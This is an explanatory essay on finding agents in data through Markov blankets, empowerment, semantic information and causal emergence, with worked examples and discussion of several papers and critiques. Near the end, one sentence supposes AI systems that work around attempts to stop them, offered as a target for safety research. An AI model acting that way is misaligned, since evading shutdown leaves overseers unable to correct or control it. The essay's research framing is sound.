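Suppose a room is cold half the time, and a thermometer correctly reads "cold" or "warm" 90 per cent of the time. A switch turns the heating on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm, but does the opposite 10 per cent of the time. In a cold room, the heating is on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if the thermometer reads cold, the heating is on with probability 0.9 whether or not the room is cold. The reading is therefore a blanket between the heating and the room. Learning whether the room is cold gives 0.32 bits of information about the heating to someone who hasn't seen the reading, and none to someone who has. If cold air also made the switch stick, the reading would no longer be enough,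 and the blanket would have to include the temperature of the switch.

That example describes a single moment. Over time the heating also warms the room, so influence runs both ways. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, allow this as long as the inside and the outside never affect each other directly. Researchers often divide the blanket into sensory variables, such as the thermometer reading, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, such as the radiator, which carry it outwards. Beck and Ramstead classify objects by the statistics of their blankets. Two thermostats are of the same type if their readings and switching follow the same pattern, even if one contains a bending metal strip and the other a chip. Since the pattern also depends on how the room responds, an object's type is relative to an environment.

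Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, distinguishes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's original concept of a Markov blanket, a property of a graph of variables, from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's reading of it as the physical boundary of a system. Friston's reading belongs to the free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps its form over time behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings and keeping its own surprise low.

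### Memory and influence

Once a system's boundary has been identified, one can look for memory inside it. A variable counts as memory if its past helps to predict the system's next state even when the rest of the system's present state is known. This test is close to Bertschinger's measure of autonomy and has a similar weakness, because a variable that merely changes slowly also passes it. The same kind of calculation can show whether something inside one system predicts what another system will do.

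Influence needs a different measure, because what a system does is a poor guide to what it could do. Empowerment is the most information that a system's actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O′)

Here A is the action, O′ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that this measures only potential influence, so a person sitting still has as much empowerment as they would if they were looking for the exit from the same spot.

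*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that if a system has perfect control and can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ N bits. Suppose a creature on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and always sees which square it is on. In the open, it can end up on any of five squares after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Next to a wall, one of the moves leaves it where it is, so it has four possible outcomes and its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, it has three possible outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits.

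Looking two steps ahead increases the differences. The creature can then reach 13 squares in the open (3.7 bits), nine at a wall (3.2) and six in a corner (2.6). But the calculation soon takes a lot of computation, since there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, sequences of ten actions. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that in practice people often have to approximate empowerment.

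If a creature can only step left or right and slips the wrong way one time in ten, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The mover that steps towards its food nine times in ten has an MEG score of 0.53 too. Both figures come from the same formula, but they measure different things. A creature that never slips but chooses its steps by tossing a coin has an empowerment of 1 bit and an MEG of 0 for any place on the line.

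Influence also counts only if the system can observe it. Someone who posts anonymous letters and never learns their effects may change many lives without being empowered in this sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in its definition, which selects the parts of the future state that count. If the creature on the grid can see only which column it is in, it can distinguish three outcomes in the open, so its empowerment there is 1.6 bits, the same as in a corner with full vision.

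Empowerment can't identify agents by itself, because someone must first specify which variables are actions. If the position of a tap counts as its action and the flow of water as its observation, a tap with ten settings has 3.3 bits of empowerment, more than the creature's one-step empowerment anywhere on the grid. A blanket helps only if it identifies the active variables without anyone labelling them by hand.

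### Information that a system needs to persist

Most things carry a lot of information about their surroundings. You can infer something about the weather from a rock's temperature, for example. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to pick out the information that matters to a system itself. They call this semantic information and define it as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

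To measure it, a researcher divides the world into a system and an environment and chooses a timescale. The researcher then compares what normally happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the two at the start, leaving everything else the same. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments:

- *Rocks, over a year.* Swapping rocks between fields scrambles the information, but the rocks are no more likely to crumble into dust.
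- *Hurricanes, over an hour.* A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but one moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air does about as well as before.
- *Birds that store food, over a year.* A bird moved to a strange forest can't find its stores, so it is more likely to die.

Only the birds depend much on the information they have. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability, or how well it persists, as the negative of the entropy of its later states, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places contains food. If it eats, it ends up in one particular state. If not, it dies and decays into one of eight other states with equal probability. With this knowledge it always eats, so the entropy is 0. If the knowledge is scrambled, it goes to the right place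 only half the time, and the entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits. The knowledge is worth the difference, 2.5 bits of viability.

The researcher finds the amount of semantic information separately, by scrambling as much information as possible without reducing viability and measuring what is left. If the animal has one bit of information about the food and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival, only the one bit is semantic information. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

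An ordinary bacterium gathers information as it swims, while the bird already has its information at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore use separate measures, observed semantic information for the bacterium and stored semantic information for the bird.

Their measure quantifies self-maintenance, which Barandiaran's definition of agency does not, but it has some of the same difficulties. The hunger striker uses what he knows to starve, so some of his information may have negative value. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of existence. If a cold snap froze every bird into the same state, the entropy would be low even though all the birds were dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system can maintain itself, or even that it is still the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. One could instead use the probability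 that the system is still in a viable state, but nobody can list the viable states of even a single bacterium.

The researcher also chooses the timescale. Over one second, a bird's memory of its food stores does not help it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions to maximise semantic information, which might let a computer find agents automatically.

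### Comparing a few systems

A small example shows what the last step of the procedure might look like. Like the earlier table, this one marks each verdict as stated or derived.

| System | Has a boundary | Empowerment | Needs information to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes (derived) | None, if it has no actions to choose from (derived) | Hardly, over a year (stated) |
| Flame on a fuse | Yes, and it moves (stated) | None, for the same reason (derived) | Hardly, if one fuse is much like another (derived) |
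| Hurricane | Yes, roughly (derived) | None, for the same reason (derived) | Hardly, over an hour (stated) |
| Thermostat | Yes, if its sensor and switch form the blanket (derived) | Up to 1 bit per decision (derived) | Hardly, since it would last as long in another room (derived) |
| Bacterium | Yes, its membrane (derived) | Above zero (derived) | Yes, to find food (stated) |
| Food-storing bird | Yes (derived) | Above zero (derived) | Yes, over a year (stated) |

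All six systems have boundaries. The thermostat, the bacterium and the bird can also influence what they later observe, but only the bacterium and the bird need information in order to persist. If this pattern held for hundreds of systems, researchers could name three nested clusters without deciding which one to call "agents".

Six hand-picked cases can't show that the pattern is general. A real study would also have to guard against coincidences. Twenty measurements form 190 pairs, and even if all the measurements were unrelated, nine or ten pairs would on average pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, so researchers would need to check any clusters on new systems.

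### Objects found in simulations

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is the most developed attempt to find boundaries in data. It starts from recordings of many small elements, such as points along a fuse, and labels each element at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or outside. The labels can change over time, so the boundary can move, but an element's label can't change from inside to outside without first changing to boundary. A few hidden variables summarise what the elements with each label are doing. The algorithm alternates between estimating these variables from the labels and estimating the labels from the variables.

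A fuse recorded at 200 points has 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible labellings at each moment, and a great many of them contain blankets. Every element of a physical system has a blanket at every moment because it interacts with its neighbours. Beck and Ramstead therefore need a further principle to choose among labellings, and they use parsimony, preferring the labelling that gives the simplest adequate description of the whole system. They ran the program at least ten times on each of four simulations and reported the best-scoring run.

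In Newton's cradle, a desk toy with a row of five hanging balls, an older method with fixed boundaries always found one object centred on the middle ball. In the new algorithm's most common solution, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the stationary balls are its environment. The balls that have just collided briefly become the boundary. In another common solution, the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both descriptions make sense, so even with fixed variables the data may not determine where the object is.

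For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead trained the program on 200 simulated flames, which burned at varying speeds and sometimes went out. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. This answers critics who said that Markov blankets can't describe flames because the material in a flame keeps changing. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored lower. Oddly, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's internal variable mostly tracked its heat output.

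The third simulation was the Lorenz attractor, in which a point moves chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" on one loop, "environment" on the other, and "boundary" as it crossed between them. These labels usefully divide the motion into phases, but we wouldn't ordinarily call one phase an object and the other its surroundings.

In the last simulation, particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are the same part at different stages, because the algorithm classifies a membrane as a new kind of object when it starts to behave differently.

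The results identify objects but don't distinguish agents from other objects. A swinging ball and a flame both count as objects, and the method doesn't test for goals, memory or adaptation. Beck and Ramstead claim only to have found objects, and they say their labels have no special metaphysical status beyond being useful for prediction and compression. This version of the algorithm isn't yet reliable for prediction, because it assumes linear dynamics and treats everything else as noise.

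Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, pursue a similar goal with a different method. They look for large-scale processes that behave as dynamical systems in their own right, with laws distinct from those of the parts. Their method could also identify a flame or a flock of birds without showing whether either is an agent.

### A program that looks for agents

Another project looks for agents directly. Its program takes unlabelled time series, discards variables that hardly change, and groups the rest by mutual information. It then checks whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak of information because no real boundary is perfectly tight. If the check fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it classifies the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

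The test data came from a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. The program could recover groups from this data, but it made mistakes. It quickly merged controllers into a single agent if they shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged devices that all did the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. It tended to put variables that seldom changed in the wrong category, and the developer altered the simulated controllers to avoid this problem.

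These mistakes matter because agents often interact and often behave alike. On the blanket test, two people in conversation might count as one agent. It may be right to treat an ant colony as one agent, but the program merges things because they are correlated, not because they share a goal. The developer reports no error rates and says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

The simulation also contained no hard cases for the program to reject. It consisted of controllers and their surroundings, so any bounded group the program found was a controller. If the data had included a flame, the blanket test would not have ruled it out. The developer proposes adding measures of memory and inferring each group's goals from its inputs and outputs. These additions might help exclude a flame, but the program doesn't include them yet.

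### Causal emergence

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes looking for agents at the scale where causes and effects are clearest. It uses a measure called effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state if the current state were set at random, with every possible state equally likely.

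Suppose a fly is in a house with four rooms. Three are connected, and a fly in one of them is equally likely to be in any of the three a minute later. The fourth is sealed. If the fly starts in a random room, the uncertainty about its next room is 2 bits. Knowing the starting room reduces this to 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, on average. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. The house can also be described as having only two places, the connected part and the sealed room. The fly always stays in the same place, so if it is equally likely to start in either, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description gives a clearer link between cause and effect, which is called causal emergence.

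The draft's method is to try many ways of grouping states, keep the one with the most effective information, and then work out which parts of the system exchange information at that scale. Clusters whose parts are strongly linked to each other but weakly linked to the rest of the system are supposed to be the agents. The draft's central claim is that in systems shaped by selection, the scale with the most effective information is also where Markov blankets form, because selection favours systems that control their own future.

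The draft contains no data or experiments. Its figures of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.1 bits for three scales are only illustrations, so the method has not yet recovered any agents or objects. The argument also has weak points. In the fly example, the coarser scale separates two parts of a house, neither of which is an agent. The draft measures a subsystem's "causal power" by the share of uncertainty about the future that the subsystem removes, so a barometer would have causal power over tomorrow's weather. Selection for persistence doesn't always favour control, since a dormant seed can survive for years while controlling almost nothing.

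Experimenters could test the claim by applying both methods to simulated organisms before and after many generations of selection. If the claim is right, the two sets of boundaries should agree better afterwards.

### Whether blankets belong to the world or the model

The best-known criticism of this use of blankets is *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes "Pearl blankets", tools for drawing inferences in a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. Empirical work supports the use of Pearl blankets, but they can't settle philosophical questions about where an agent ends. Using Friston blankets to settle those questions requires strong theoretical assumptions. The paper argues that much of the literature confuses the two by treating a blanket found in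 a model as a real boundary in the world.

In the thermostat example, the thermometer reading was a blanket only in the model where cold air didn't affect the switch. Someone who never measured the switch's temperature could therefore draw the boundary in the wrong place without noticing.

One commentator replied that all knowledge comes through models, so the difference between blankets in models and blankets in the world can't be as deep as the critics think. This reply is hasty, because some models hold up against new evidence and others don't. A better defence of the bottom-up approach is that it needs only Pearl blankets, the kind in models. Researchers who only want to know which descriptions predict well don't need to claim that a blanket is a real boundary, and Beck and Ramstead make no such claim for theirs. But these researchers can't then use blankets to settle where the mind ends.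 Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for that anyway.

Another objection is that blankets also surround things that are not agents. Researchers have applied even Friston blankets to single neurons and eyes, as well as to whole organisms. Beck commented in an online discussion that an object is defined by the statistics of its blanket and not just by having one. This is a fair answer as long as the blanket is only the first step of the procedure. Two proposals add a further test, which implies that the blanket itself doesn't identify agents. One is to require that a moderate amount of information crosses an agent's boundary, because a rock exchanges too little with its surroundings and pure noise is not distinct from them. The other is to look at what happens after damage, since a person hit with a hammer may recover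 but a rock stays broken.

### Boundaries that move

In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes an objection he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in a model of the world. In a physical model, the variables describe what is at each place at each time. A blanket can then surround something that stays still or moves predictably, but not most agents, because they move in response to what they sense.

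Suppose a mouse sits between two squares and runs to the left or the right, depending on where it hears a noise. A Markov blanket around the left square contains the mouse only half the time, while one around both squares always contains the mouse but also includes some empty floor. Waiting to see which way the mouse runs doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone looks. One could replace the squares with variables that follow the mouse, such as the temperature of its skin wherever it is. But Demski argued that anyone who can define such variables has already found the mouse and doesn't need a blanket to locate it.

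John Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of anything one can calculate from the original model's variables, including the temperature of the mouse's skin, and not just the variables themselves. Demski then withdrew the objection, explaining in an added note that it rested on the wrong assumption that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea still lacks an account of where the agent is.

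The withdrawal makes blanket variables harder to find, because if they can be any function of the physical ones, there are vastly more candidates to search. It may also be unclear which of them are causes and which are effects, and we need to know that to identify an agent's inputs and outputs. One commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one and requiring that changes made in either have matching results in the other. Beck and Ramstead's flame example shows that a program can find a moving boundary in at least some cases, although a flame on a fuse can move in only one direction, unlike a mouse.

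### Variables and the ontology behind them

Critics can also object that the approach assumes an ontology from the start. Labelling a variable "player 1's position" already assumes that there is a player. Removing the labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still chose what to record, how often and in how much detail. For example, the creature on the grid lost 0.7 bits of empowerment in the open when its sensor reported only columns, though its body and surroundings hadn't changed.

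Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, show how early such choices are made. In a toy universe like the one in Biehl's thesis, they define a pattern as acting at a given moment if a different pattern could have been in the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and then continued differently. No one could therefore have predicted what the pattern did from its surroundings alone. But the definition applies only after someone has chosen which patterns count as entities. Biehl and Polani rely on that choice, or on a later condition about goals, to exclude random flickers, which would otherwise count as acting.

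This dependence on choices is a form of frame-dependence, and no method can avoid it completely. But some starting points require far fewer assumptions than others. Researchers who record the brightness of every pixel in a film assume that brightness matters, but not that the film contains animals. They can also repeat the analysis with different variables, time steps and levels of detail. A boundary that appears in nearly all of these analyses is unlikely to result from any one choice. Researchers can improve their variables as they use them, through the kind of epistemic iteration that Chang found in the history of thermometers.

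### Knowing which clusters matter

The hardest objection is that without the everyday concept, nobody would know which clusters to care about. Measuring enough systems will produce many clusters, such as things that expand when heated and things that reflect red light. Even Beck and Ramstead wanted their algorithm's results to agree largely with human intuition, and they called labellings sensible or less sensible partly on that basis. If intuition has to judge the results, the procedure still depends on the everyday concept.

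One reply is that a cluster matters if it helps predict properties other than those used to construct it. Chemists had reason to keep gold as a category because samples that matched in some respects turned out to match in others. By that standard, the bacterium and the bird belong together only if their shared scores help predict something else about them, such as how they respond to injury.

Researchers can also choose a category to suit their purposes. Possati starts with Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which finds whichever boundary the data best support, and adds requirements for what a product such as a cup has to do. In simulations with weak data, these requirements largely determined which kind of boundary his version found. Researchers who study agents could also build their purposes into the search, and say so. Someone worried about losing control of AI systems, for example, might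 look for the cluster that best predicts whether a system will work around attempts to stop it.

These replies show that researchers need not treat the everyday concept as the final authority. But they will probably still draw many of their questions from it. Few people would think to measure whether a system works around obstacles if they had no idea of something trying to get somewhere. Using the concept as a source of questions is a weaker dependence than using it as a definition, because researchers can drop a question that turns out to be badly posed and still keep the measurements.

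Researchers could also test this approach directly against the everyday concept. They could measure a hundred varied systems and sort them into clusters, while a separate group of people rated how much each system seemed like an agent. They could then compare how well the clusters and the ratings predicted something new, such as what each system does when its usual route to some outcome is blocked. If the ratings did as well as the clusters, this would show that the everyday concept works beyond people and animals, and formalising it would look more promising. If the clusters did much better, researchers would have a good reason to use them instead of the everyday concept.
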